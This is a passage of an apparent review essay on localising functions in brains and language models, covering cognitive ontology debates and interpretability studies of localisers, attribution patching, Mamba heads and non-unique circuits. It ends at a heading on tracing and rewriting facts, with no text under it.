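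Failures are useful in this strategy because they suggest that the researcher has divided the task wrongly or not far enough. They may even show that what was treated as one ability is several. Ylikoski quotes a proposal that "the visual system" may be a collection of largely independent systems, most of which play no part in building a conscious picture of the world.

If every failure is a reason to divide the task again, no result can count against localisation. The unmixing of P and Q shows how easy it is to find localisation when the functions can be chosen freely enough. Bechtel and Richardson acknowledge that their strategy is fallible, and it has worked well in cell biology and genetics. But to use it as evidence about a particular network, a researcher has to test the final list of functions on something that was not used to produce it.

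### The dispute over the brain's functions

Neuroscientists met the same difficulty as brain scans accumulated. A region in the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, is more active when people look at words than at checkerboards, and researchers gave it the function of identifying the visual forms of words. But Klein's *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses* lists other tasks that activate it, including naming colours, naming pictures and reading braille by touch. Activity in the region is therefore weak evidence of reading. For example, if a region is active in 90 per cent of reading tasks and 60 per cent of other tasks, and one task in five involves reading, only 27 per cent of the tasks that activate it involve reading.

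In 2005 Cathy Price and Karl Friston argued that the problem was the list of functions, or "cognitive ontology". According to Klein, they wanted a label for each region general enough to explain every pattern of activation, so that researchers could infer the region's function from its activity and predict its activity from its function. For the fusiform region they suggested "sensorimotor integration".

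Klein objects that such a label fits nearly all of the cortex and does not explain why reading involves this region and not another. Similarly, the pistons of a diesel truck normally drive the wheels, but they slow the truck down when the driver uses the engine brake. Each description is informative in its own context. A description that covers both, such as "the pistons speed the truck up or slow it down", is true of almost everything under the bonnet. General labels do sometimes work. Klein's example is software that splits a signal into frequencies. It serves one purpose in compressing pictures and another in separating audio channels, but performs the same transformation in both.

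The adder is another such case, because "adds two numbers" is true in every program that uses the circuit and distinguishes the adder from a register. The most general label, "switches a current", is true of all 3,510 transistors, so it distinguishes none of them. Price and Friston's proposal therefore depends on whether brain regions have labels that hold across tasks and still distinguish one region from another, which only research can settle.

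Russell Poldrack and collaborators proposed something more radical, which was to rebuild the list of functions from brain data, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. In a 2010 study that Klein describes, Agatha Lenartowicz, Poldrack and colleagues collected published scans for four supposed components of self-control: choosing a response, suppressing a response, switching between tasks, and holding things in memory. They trained a classifier to distinguish the components by their patterns of brain activity. It did well except on task switching, which suggests that task switching may not belong on the list.

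This test is a sensible way to remove categories but a weaker reason to keep them. A classifier could also tell the mixed scores P and Q apart, because they rely on the two units in clearly different proportions, although neither is a basic function of that network. Klein also notes that the patterns in the 2010 study overlapped too much to assign any of the components to a particular region.

Researchers also cannot tell from scans alone which tasks count as different. Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues found that one region responds more to faces than to houses, and concluded that recognising faces is a separate process. Alumit Ishai and colleagues examined the same contrast but treated recognising faces and recognising houses as two cases of object recognition, and took the difference in activity as a clue to how that one process works. Both interpretations depend on how the researchers classified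 the tasks before looking at the scan.

Michael Anderson's theory of neural reuse holds that the brain commonly uses the same circuits for many purposes. There are two ways to describe such a circuit. An iCog essay by the philosopher Burnston places Anderson's 2010 paper among attempts to find one computation that an area performs on whatever information it receives. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites Anderson's later book for the possibility that the best description of a region depends on what is happening elsewhere in the brain.

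Burnston defends the second kind of description, called contextualism, with evidence from a visual area called MT. Textbooks describe MT as representing motion. More than 93 per cent of its cells also respond to an object's rough distance, many of them even when nothing moves, and most respond to the tilt and slant of surfaces. On Burnston's view, the function of MT is an open-ended list of what it represents and in which contexts. Another area, V4, also responds to moving edges and surface depth, but in different contexts, so the lists still distinguish the two areas.

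Critics worry that an open-ended list predicts nothing. Burnston replies that it provides a starting hypothesis for each new context, which is that the area will do one of the things already on its list. An experiment may instead show that the area does nothing there, or that the list needs another entry. Burnston also argues that no single computational model covers everything MT does, and that any model general enough to try would fit virtually any brain area. This is a reasonable argument for MT, though the adder shows that it need not hold for every circuit. The drawback is that a list with an entry for every context grows with the number of experiments.

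After twenty years of this dispute, researchers still have not agreed on a list of functions. One reason, according to *Language and/or memory*, is that most brain areas serve many abilities and most abilities involve many areas. Some researchers have still applied categories from brain research to language models.

### Testing a division

One division of behaviour might be better than another because it predicts the effects of damage on new tasks, describes the results in fewer terms, yields double dissociations, matches the steps of the algorithm that the network carries out, or stays the same from one network to the next. These criteria are all reasonable, but they sometimes favour different divisions.

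In the microprocessor study, Jonas and Kording's discussion suggests that the 186 transistors that each stopped only one game include some for Donkey Kong and some for Space Invaders. If so, the two games show a complete double dissociation, since one lesion stops Donkey Kong and spares Space Invaders while another does the reverse. Treating each game as a function is still the wrong division for predicting what a damaged chip will do with a fourth game.

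Even a correct list of algorithmic steps may yield no dissociation. Suppose a network first identifies a word and then looks up its meaning, and only the final answer is scored. Removing either step loses the answer, so each step gets a Shapley value of ½. To separate the steps, the experimenter has to score each one on its own output and, when the first is removed, use activation patching to give the second a correct input. This requires a good guess at the algorithm. Testing that guess also requires restricting the maps allowed between the algorithm and the network, since Sutter and colleagues proved that unrestricted maps can align a network with any algorithm for its task.

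Counting terms can favour different functions depending on how many tests we run. Suppose X and Y each depend on their own k units, and each of the n tests is a version of P or Q. If X and Y are the functions, every test uses both, so we need 2n entries to record which functions the tests use and 2k to record which units the functions depend on. If P and Q are the functions, each test uses only one, which takes n entries, but each function depends on all 2k units, which takes 4k. X and Y therefore need fewer entries when n is less than 2k, and P and Q need fewer when n is greater than 2k.

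| Tests | Units | Entries with X and Y | Entries with P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| 20 | 10 | 50 | 40 |

Running more tests of the same two kinds on the unchanged network makes P and Q the simpler description, even though X and Y still give the cleaner double dissociation.

Stability across networks tends to favour coarse functions. Two processors may both add bytes but have adders made from different gates, so "adds two bytes" applies to both chips while the smaller steps inside the adder differ. "Runs Donkey Kong" applies to every chip that can play the game, so if stability were our only criterion, we would again choose the functions that misled Jonas and Kording.

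Prediction on new tasks deserves the most weight, because it is the hardest criterion to satisfy by redefining the functions after seeing the results. In the worm, for example, a researcher could derive two components from three attractants, use a few lesions to estimate how the response to the fourth depends on them, and then predict the effects of the remaining lesions. This test would be weak with only four attractants but strong with forty.

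We cannot use predictive accuracy to choose between the pair X and Y and the pair P and Q, because each pair can be calculated from the other. If a new task succeeds only when X and Y both succeed, and each is scored 0 or 1, its score is XY. The same score can be written less conveniently as (10PQ − 3P² − 3Q²)/4. Results on new tasks can rule out using only the average of X and Y, because averaging loses information, but the choice between the two pairs depends on which is more convenient for a given purpose.

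A dealer who sells damaged chips to people who only play Donkey Kong can reasonably treat Donkey Kong as a function and record which transistors it needs. A programmer who wants to know which new programs a damaged chip can still run should think in terms of adders and registers. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that many disputes about cognitive categories might disappear if researchers accepted several equally valid divisions, as biologists accept overlapping ways of classifying organisms. That seems right for divisions that make the same predictions. But a division is not equally valid if it makes worse predictions for the purpose at hand, as the dealer's would if the programmer used it to predict which new programs will run.

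## Evidence from dividing the abilities of language models

Researchers who study language models can borrow a list of functions from brain science even while neuroscientists argue about it. One advantage of such a list is that nobody drew it up by looking inside a language model, so nobody can have adjusted it to make a model look localised.

The brain's language network is a set of areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, that respond more to sentences than to strings of invented words. The multiple demand network responds more to hard problems than to easy ones, whether in arithmetic, logic or computer code. The theory-of-mind network becomes active when people think about what someone else believes or wants. A fourth network supports everyday reasoning about physical objects. Evidence from brain lesions supports at least one of these divisions, because people with damage confined to the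 language areas lose much of their language but can largely still calculate, reason and understand other minds.

### A brain-scanning test for language models

To find one of these networks in a particular person, neuroscientists use a localiser, a pair of contrasting stimulus sets shown in a scanner. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave language models the same 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words that scanner studies use. Their units were the entries of the running total after each layer, 131,072 of them in a model with 32 layers of 4,096 entries. For each unit they calculated

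t = (mean for sentences − mean for non-words) / standard error of the difference

and took the 1 per cent of units with the highest t as the model's language network. They then silenced those units and compared the damage with that from equal numbers of randomly chosen units.

Removing the selected units had a drastic effect on all ten models. Mistral 7B then continued "The quick brown fox" with repetitions of "fool", but it still produced "jumps over the lazy dog" when random units were removed instead. Removing the selected 0.125 per cent of units lowered scores on three sets of language tests by 0.8 standard deviations, while removing random units lowered them by 0.1. The selected units also responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences, as the brain's language areas do.

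This shows that the units are necessary for language, but not that they are specialised for it. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units cannot understand its input and so cannot do any task posed in words. Patients with damaged language areas can still do sums, but nobody could tell whether this model had kept that ability.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, raise the further doubt that a method that looks for large differences in activation will tend to select outlier neurons, and zeroing these would do great damage whatever their function. Their activations can be up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even storing their values imprecisely ruins a model. This objection is weaker against a t value than against a raw difference, because multiplying a unit's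 activations by 20 does not change its t value. But an outlier can still have a high t, and a random 1 per cent of units will usually miss it. Comparing the language units with random units of similar activation size would show whether activation size explains the damage.

The same method gave mixed results for the other networks. For the multiple demand network, AlKhamissi and colleagues contrasted sums using numbers from 100 to 200 with sums using numbers from 1 to 20. If the selected units handle demanding problems, removing them should do more harm as questions get harder. Three of ten models showed this on a mathematics test. For theory of mind, they contrasted ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or sign. Four of ten models did worse on a test of beliefs with the selected units removed than with random units removed.

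### When the control lesions do as much harm

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated the arithmetic and theory-of-mind experiments on a larger scale, using 11 language models and 5 models that also accept pictures, with 3 to 90 billion parameters each. They zeroed the top 1 per cent of units and measured the damage with three theory-of-mind tests and three mathematics tests. As controls, they zeroed the 1 per cent of units with the lowest activation and 15 random draws of 1 per cent.

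Removing the top units did not do significantly more harm than removing the controls. On one mathematics test, removing the *least* active units did significantly more harm than removing either the top or the random ones. The cross-task comparison counted even more against the method, since removing the arithmetic units hurt performance on all three theory-of-mind tests more than removing the theory-of-mind units did.

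One likely reason is that a contrast cancels whatever its two conditions share. Consider two imaginary units in a model that does sums:

| Unit | Activation, hard sums | Activation, easy sums | Difference | Harm if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the numbers | 10 | 10 | 0 | large |
| Registers three-digit numbers | 6 | 1 | 5 | none |

The localiser selects the second unit and rejects the first. Contrasting stories about beliefs with stories about photographs has a similar problem, because both require the reader to remember how things used to be. A test about a moved object relies heavily on that ability, but the contrast excludes the units that support it. The negative result is therefore stronger evidence against these localisers than against the existence of theory-of-mind units.

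Jamaa and colleagues recommend broader stimuli, and Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used them to investigate whether theory of mind shares units with pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. They used GPT-5 to generate 100 stories for each condition of four localisers, which cover false beliefs, communicative intentions, economic games and moral responsibility. The economic games are especially tightly controlled because the target and control conditions use the same story with different questions. In one story, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, a glitch turns the offer into 1 euro, and Ben rejects it. The target question asks what Ben believes about Nora, and the control question asks how much money Ben ends up with.

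Tsvilodub and colleagues zeroed up to 1 per cent of units in 20 models and, as a control, zeroed equal numbers of the least selective units. Averaged over all models and localisers, zeroing the theory-of-mind units harmed theory of mind by 0.25 and pragmatics by 0.30 on the scale of their statistical model. These effects were only 0.06 and 0.07 larger than those of the control lesion, so most of the damage did not depend on choosing the theory-of-mind units. The harm to pragmatics was also not credibly larger than the harm to general language tests (difference 0.17, 95 per cent interval −0.07 to 0.41).

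The most effective lesions also harmed entity tracking, which is keeping track of what is where. So theory of mind and pragmatics may share units for reasoning about minds, or they may both rely on something less social. Neuroscientists have found that the two abilities use overlapping brain areas in people, so it would not be surprising if they shared some units in language models.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

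*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) replaced the localiser with attribution patching, which estimates how much each neuron affects the answer. It used 46 tasks: 8 in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning. Each task consists of matched pairs with different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" calls for "are", and "The key on the table" calls for "is". In a social task, Ali has just won or just lost a competition, and the model has to say how Ali feels.

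The experiment covered six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. For sets of equal size, two tasks therefore share about 23 per cent of their neurons within a domain and 6 per cent across domains. Random sets of this size would overlap by only about 0.05 per cent, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance.

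A clustering algorithm set to form four groups, with no other information about the domains, largely recovered them. Its adjusted Rand index was 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

In the lesion experiment, Han and colleagues tested whether neurons selected for one task (the source) matter for another (the target). While the model worked on the target task, they replaced those neurons' activations with the ones the neurons would have had on the other member of the target pair. Accuracy on the target task fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not.

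| Domain of the removed neurons | Fall on other tasks in the domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning has most of the weight in the average because its 20 tasks form 380 of the 580 ordered pairs within domains. Giving each domain equal weight lowers the within-domain fall to 19.1 points, still about eight times the fall across domains. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference was not statistically significant.

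This is much closer to a double dissociation than any result from the localisers. For example, Han and colleagues asked a model how a rubber band changes when left in a hot car. Zeroing the top 5 per cent of language neurons led to mistakes in grammar and word forms but left the physics correct. Zeroing the physical-reasoning neurons had the opposite effect.

### Could the prompts explain the four groups?

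Social tasks mention people and feelings, while physical tasks mention objects and materials, so neurons might separate the tasks by topic rather than by the reasoning they require. To test this, Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, measured in four ways, and compared the clusters with the four domains. The clusters that matched best came from a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences, and they scored only 0.39. Clusters based on shared words scored 0.12, and those based on token representations at the input of one of the six models scored 0.04.

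They also tried to predict the overlap between each pair of tasks from both prompt similarity and whether the tasks belonged to the same domain. Domain still mattered under every measure of similarity. Its coefficient was between 0.38 and 0.47 with three of the measures, but dropped to 0.14 when the similarities came from the sentence-meaning model. Topic seems to explain a fair part of the grouping, but not all of it.

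The format of the prompts is an alternative explanation that is harder to rule out. Seven of the nine physical tasks share a template, with two worked examples before the question and a short label such as "floats" or "sinks" as the answer. The attribution scores come from the last position before the answer, where neurons that handle this format might well be active. Three social tasks also give two worked examples, so comparing them with both the physical tasks and the other social tasks would help to separate the effect of format from that of domain.

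As a baseline, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small. A model had to answer both versions of a question correctly to get credit, so chance was 25 per cent. GPT-2 scored 77 per cent on language but only 3 to 9 per cent on the three kinds of reasoning, mostly because it preferred the same answer to both versions. Its overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, and this fell to a borderline 1.6 times without the language tasks. The data and the method therefore do not automatically produce the four groups. But the other models are also about 200 to 1,000 times as large as GPT-2, so the difference could come from their size rather than their ability to reason. A large model that had been trained too briefly to solve the tasks would be a better baseline.

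### Grammar and its uses

Hanna and colleagues tested a broader division, between formal and functional competence, from *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023). Formal competence is getting the form of language right, including grammar and word choice. Functional competence is using language to do things, which also requires reasoning, knowledge of the world and an understanding of other people. The 2023 paper proposes a working definition of formal competence as the computations that take place in the human language network. Because this defines the function by its location, formal competence is localised in people by definition, but it remains open whether the same computations share a location in a model.

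Hanna and colleagues searched five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters for circuits that perform five formal and five functional tasks. Each circuit was the smallest set of top-ranked connections that preserved at least 85 per cent of the model's performance when activations from a corrupted input replaced everything else. If formal competence had its own network, formal circuits should overlap heavily with one another and hardly at all with functional ones. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal circuits, 0.11 between two functional circuits and 0.11 between a formal and a functional circuit. Circuits overlapped more within some narrower groups of tasks. The average overlap was 0.27 among the circuits for the "Mary" and "John" name task, a task about the colours of objects and a task about the contents of boxes.

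A second measure gave a different answer. Cross-task faithfulness is how well one task's circuit performs another task:

F = (circuit's score − corrupted model's score) / (full model's score − corrupted model's score)

Two circuits can perform well on each other's tasks even if they share few connections. If each has ten connections and they share one, their overlap is 1/19, or about 0.05. If that one connection accounts for 60 per cent of performance on both tasks, each circuit will score about 0.6 on the other's task. Measured by these cross-task scores, the ten tasks did separate, with no formal task grouped among the functional ones. The separation was clearer when Hanna and colleagues built the circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of connections.

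However, the scores were low. For circuits made of connections, the median score was 0.11 when one formal task's circuit was tested on another formal task, and 0.14 between functional tasks. The medians between formal and functional tasks were 0.01 and 0.05. A typical formal circuit therefore recovers about a ninth of the model's performance on another formal task. This is some evidence that the circuits for formal tasks are related, but not that they share a common grammar circuit.

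### Why the results differ

| Study | How it selects units | Units | Lesion | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Response to a contrast | Running-total entries, top 1% | Zero | Random units |
| Jamaa and colleagues | Response to a contrast | Layer outputs, top 1% | Zero | Random and least active units |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues | Response to a contrast | Layer outputs, up to 1% | Zero | Least selective units |
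| Han and colleagues | Estimated effect on the answer | Neurons, top 0.1% | Value from the matched input | Neurons for other domains |
| Hanna and colleagues | Estimated effect on the answer | Connections, about 1–3% | Corrupted input everywhere outside the circuit | Circuits for other tasks |

The most important difference is that a localiser ranks a unit by how differently it responds to two kinds of text, while attribution patching also multiplies this difference by the unit's influence on the answer. If one unit's activation changes by 2 with an influence of 0, and another's changes by 0.5 with an influence of 3, a localiser may well rank the first higher. Attribution patching gives the first a score of 0 and the second a score of 1.5.

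Like all patching from matched inputs, attribution patching misses whatever stays the same between the two inputs. A neuron that every kind of reasoning needs, but whose activation is the same for 86 + 15 as for 86 + 16, gets a score of zero in every domain. Some of the separation that Han and colleagues report may therefore come from leaving out neurons that the domains share. Their experiment shows that the neurons that determine which answer the model gives differ by domain, but not that the domains use different neurons overall.

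Broader stimuli may help, but the choice of contrast apparently matters more than the number of topics. In the study by Tsvilodub and colleagues, only a few localisers harmed theory of mind and pragmatics credibly more than the control lesion did, and these were based on false beliefs and economic games. The localiser built from all four story sets combined was not among them.

Removing language units destroyed everything in one study and only grammar in another, probably because the studies removed different types of unit. Both set activations to zero, and the study with the milder effect removed a larger percentage of units. Every earlier layer may have added to an entry of the running total, so zeroing that entry erases all their contributions, while zeroing a neuron inside a layer removes only what that neuron adds. However, the rubber-band illustration is a single prompt, and the two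 studies also selected their units differently.

The overlap also depends on how many units are selected. When Han and colleagues widened their selection from 0.1 to 5 per cent of neurons, the overlap became 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent across them. The ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap fell from 4.3 to 1.4, about the same as Hanna and colleagues found for their much more inclusive circuits (0.15 to 0.11). The two studies may be describing the same arrangement, despite seeming to contradict each other, with a small group of specialised neurons ranked highest and a large shared remainder below them. In the circuits, much of that remainder consists of the layers of ordinary neurons, and every such layer appears in every circuit.

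The choice of lesion changes the size of the effect. Han and colleagues repeated their experiment on one model, Qwen2.5-32B, with three replacement values. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in points, on other tasks in the same domain:

| Domain | Value from the matched input | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
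| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Under mean and zero ablation, accuracy on tasks in other domains fell by only 0.6 or 0.7 points, so the pattern still holds. But most of the headline effect comes from giving the model evidence for the wrong answer. The model still solves most problems in the domain when it lacks the neurons' information but isn't given that misleading evidence. Either the remaining neurons carry the information too, or the model can often do without it.

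### How good is the borrowed list?

Han and colleagues tested their four domains by shuffling the task labels 10,000 times, and the real labels decisively beat the shuffled ones. This is a weak test, because quite different groupings can pass it. For example, a study might have two arithmetic tasks, two coding tasks and two social tasks. The two tasks of each kind overlap by 20 per cent, arithmetic tasks overlap with coding tasks by 10 per cent, and social tasks overlap with the others by 2 per cent.

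| Grouping | Overlap within groups | Overlap across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, code, social | 20% | 4.7% |
| Arithmetic with code, social | 14.3% | 2% |
| Arithmetic with one coding task, the other coding task with social | 10.7% | 5.8% |
| Random (average) | 7.7% | 7.7% |

The first two groupings are both reasonable, but the coarser one does better when the two columns are compared by ratio, and the finer one when they are compared by difference. Even the third grouping, which splits the coding tasks for no reason, does better than chance. Recovering the domains by clustering is stronger evidence, but the clustering was set to form exactly four groups, a number taken from the borrowed list. Estimating the number of groups from the data would test whether the abilities divide naturally into four.

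The choice of tasks also makes the results fit the list of domains better. Han and colleagues assigned each task to one domain, but they note that many of the tasks have never been tested against brain activity, so the assignments are hypotheses about which brain network a person would use. They also say that predicting the end of a detective novel requires deduction, social reasoning and physical reasoning together. If many of the tasks combined domains in this way, they would form less distinct groups, even in the same model.

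They conclude that modularity may be a general feature of intelligent systems, since both brains and language models develop it. A common explanation of specialisation in the brain is that it saves energy, but nothing in a language model's training penalises the use of many neurons. They propose instead that separate neurons keep different computations from interfering with one another. The argument about energy does show that specialisation can arise without any pressure to save energy. The parallel with wings, which bats and birds evolved independently, is less convincing, because language models learn from what people write, and people already write about sums, feelings and falling objects in different ways.

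The evidence supports the borrowed list of four domains as a useful first division, most strongly for language and least for social reasoning. To show that it is the right list, researchers would have to compare it with a rival on tasks that were not used to draw up either. A rival list might include entity tracking, which is not one of the four domains. In one of these studies, lesions aimed at theory of mind damaged entity tracking, and in another, its circuit overlapped with those for names and colours. If entity tracking is a real sub-function, removing its neurons should harm performance on both false-belief stories and puzzles about the contents of boxes, but not on social questions that require no tracking. If the four-domain list is right, the damage should be confined to social reasoning.

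## Whether there is one right location, and whether knowing it helps to change the network

Even if two researchers agree on a function, on the units to count and on how to remove them, they may find different sets of units that each pass the tests they agreed on.

### Two sets of heads in Mamba-2

Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, ran into this problem in Mamba, a family of language models that work without attention. A Mamba model carries a compressed summary of the text from one token to the next, and a gate sets how strongly each new token overwrites the summary. The gate opens unusually wide at boundary tokens, such as line breaks and the marker that begins a text. Every channel (one entry of a layer's activations) has its own gate in Mamba-1, while Mamba-2 groups channels into heads and uses one gate for all the channels in a head.

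Jiang and Zhang first picked out the "specialists", heads whose gate signal rises at the beginning-of-text marker but not at other kinds of boundary. In a model with 2.7 billion parameters, these made up 5 per cent of the heads. They then chose a second set of 254 heads by taking those with the highest activation. The two sets had only 13 heads in common, about as many as two random sets of that size would share. The table gives the rise in prediction error, in nats, beyond the rise from removing equal numbers of random heads:

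| Heads removed | Error on a text's first eight tokens | Error on line breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| Most active heads | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| Specialists without the 13 shared heads | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Most active heads without the 13 | −0.16 | 1.68 |

On the first eight tokens, the most active heads did no more harm than random heads once the 13 shared heads were excluded, so the two sets differ less than their membership suggests. On line breaks, both sets did harm even without the shared heads. In a smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the specialists did less harm than random heads once the shared heads were excluded, while the most active heads did more.

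Removing either of the two sets in Mamba-2 does harm, so they are more like two steps that the model needs than two copies of the same mechanism. If they were copies, removing one would do little damage. The function's location would then be larger than either set, and a single measurement may pick out only part of it.

The signal used to identify the specialists also contributed little to their effect on the error. Suppressing the heads' output raised the error by 1.5 to 7.3 nats, depending on the model and the tokens, but perturbing the gate signal changed it by at most 0.16. The perturbation left a learned constant in the gate, so it tested only the part of the signal that varies with the input. Before running the analysis, Jiang and Zhang had also predicted that at least three of four other measures of the boundary effect would overlap with their specialists by more than 0.4. The overlaps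 were between 0.07 and 0.15, where chance is about 0.05. Each measure assigned what the researchers called the boundary effect to largely different units.

The simple picture fit Mamba-1 better. Removing the specialist channels raised the error on a text's first tokens by 3.76 nats more than removing random channels did in the smallest model, and by 2.13 nats more in the largest. Perturbing the gate signal also produced most of this increase. Jiang and Zhang suspect that a shared gate forces each Mamba-2 head to deal with several kinds of boundary, although the two families also differ in other ways. But other channels mattered in Mamba-1 too. When the largest model had to retrieve a fact planted in a long text, removing either the specialists or equally active non-specialist channels cut its successes from 30 out of 30 to none. In Mamba-2, removing the corresponding non-specialist channels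 did almost no harm.

### Sets that are enough

All these lesions test which units a model needs. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked instead for sets of connections that are sufficient on their own. They searched GPT-2 for a small set that would let it choose between "Mary" and "John" with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first set. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections out of about 32,500, and shared 96, compared with about 46 expected by chance. GPT-2 chose the right name every time with either set.

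Chen and colleagues conclude that the task has no unique location. They distinguish this from self-repair, because they think both mechanisms are already at work in the undamaged model. Another of their results makes this doubtful. When they removed the first set and kept everything else, including 1,193 of the second set's connections, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, no better than guessing. The second set therefore cannot act as a backup for the first, either because the 96 connections they share matter a great deal or because the rest of the network outweighs the second set once the first is gone.

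A search through 32,500 switches may also assemble a circuit that the intact model never uses, much as an unrestricted map can itself perform the computation it is supposed to find. There is stronger evidence that no single connection is indispensable. Chen and colleagues found a set of three connections that could do the task, and they could still find other good sets after ruling out any one of the three.

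Non-uniqueness can also come from how an experimenter counts success. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied two-step questions in three small language models. One question about *The Lion King* has the answer "Scar", which requires first identifying "Simba". Copying the activations of 12 chosen neurons from a question about the main character into this one made the models answer "Simba" instead. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and tested all 4,096 subsets of them. For some questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This was true of 3 of the 10 questions whose answer the full group could change in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

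Such alternatives were common when the model was unsure. They existed for 13 of 15 questions on which the right answer's lead was below 4, and for 4 of 13 on which it was larger, although Yavuz chose this dividing line after seeing some of the results. This makes sense because the neurons' effects roughly added up. Suppose that each of 12 neurons lowers the lead by 1. If the lead is 3.5, any four neurons can change the answer, so there are three groups with no neurons in common that can do it. If the lead is 6.5, changing the answer takes seven neurons, so any two groups that can do it must overlap. In both cases, many different sets of neurons can change the answer, even though each neuron's contribution is always exactly 1.

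### Copies and rival explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to test every circuit, which avoided the uncertainties of searching. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that computed the function perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit with a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activations and those of the neurons feeding it. On average, they found 535.8 such labellings per circuit.

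Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms and looking for neurons that responded to patching as each algorithm's variables should. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several operations at once reduced the number of circuits, but preferring the smallest did not narrow them to one.

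How much this matters depends on why the explanations differ. Here is a network with four hidden neurons that computes "exclusive or" of x and y in two ways at once:

P = max(0, x − y), Q = max(0, y − x), S = x + y, T = max(0, x + y − 1)

output = ½(P + Q) + ½(S − 2T)

| x, y | P + Q | S − 2T | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

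If we read any output above ¼ as "yes", P and Q can compute the answer alone, and so can S and T. P and Q detect one input without the other, while S and T count the inputs and apply a correction when both are present. The network can contain both circuits without contradiction, and this kind of non-uniqueness is harmless. But anyone who presents either one as *the* way the network works will make false predictions. For example, adding 1 to S when both inputs are 0 raises the output to ½ and changes the answer to "yes", but an explanation based only on P and Q predicts no change.

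*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes two units that can each do a job alone. Either unit passes the usual test, and choosing the smallest circuit still leaves two candidates. Changing one component at a time singles out one circuit, because only the circuit with both units predicts all the results.

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour in the same terms but propose different algorithms or different locations. By that definition P with Q is incompatible with S and T, although a fuller account can include both, so their enormous counts include some harmless cases. The damaging cases are those in which one neuron receives two labels that cannot both be right. S takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so it could stand for "at least one" or for "both", depending on whether the cutoff is 1 or 2. Checking the neurons that receive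 S's output will rule out some such labels but not necessarily all. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must cover all the network's internal states and include a justification for every component it leaves out. They also consider accepting any explanation that is useful for prediction and control. That is reasonable unless someone needs to predict the result of an intervention for which the accepted explanations predict different results.

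In larger models too, circuits can differ without reflecting different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models for a copying task, in which the model must continue "A B C D … A B C" with D. Circuits for rare tokens had different connections from circuits for common ones, which researchers would usually interpret as two mechanisms. But connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance. Even repeated searches with tokens of the same frequency returned different circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models on a task with two rules that relied on different components, and the tests distinguished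 them.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and found the opposite, that its circuits were not interchangeable. Both findings can be true because Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and varied the inputs, whereas changing how connections are removed or scored can change the function under study.

### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

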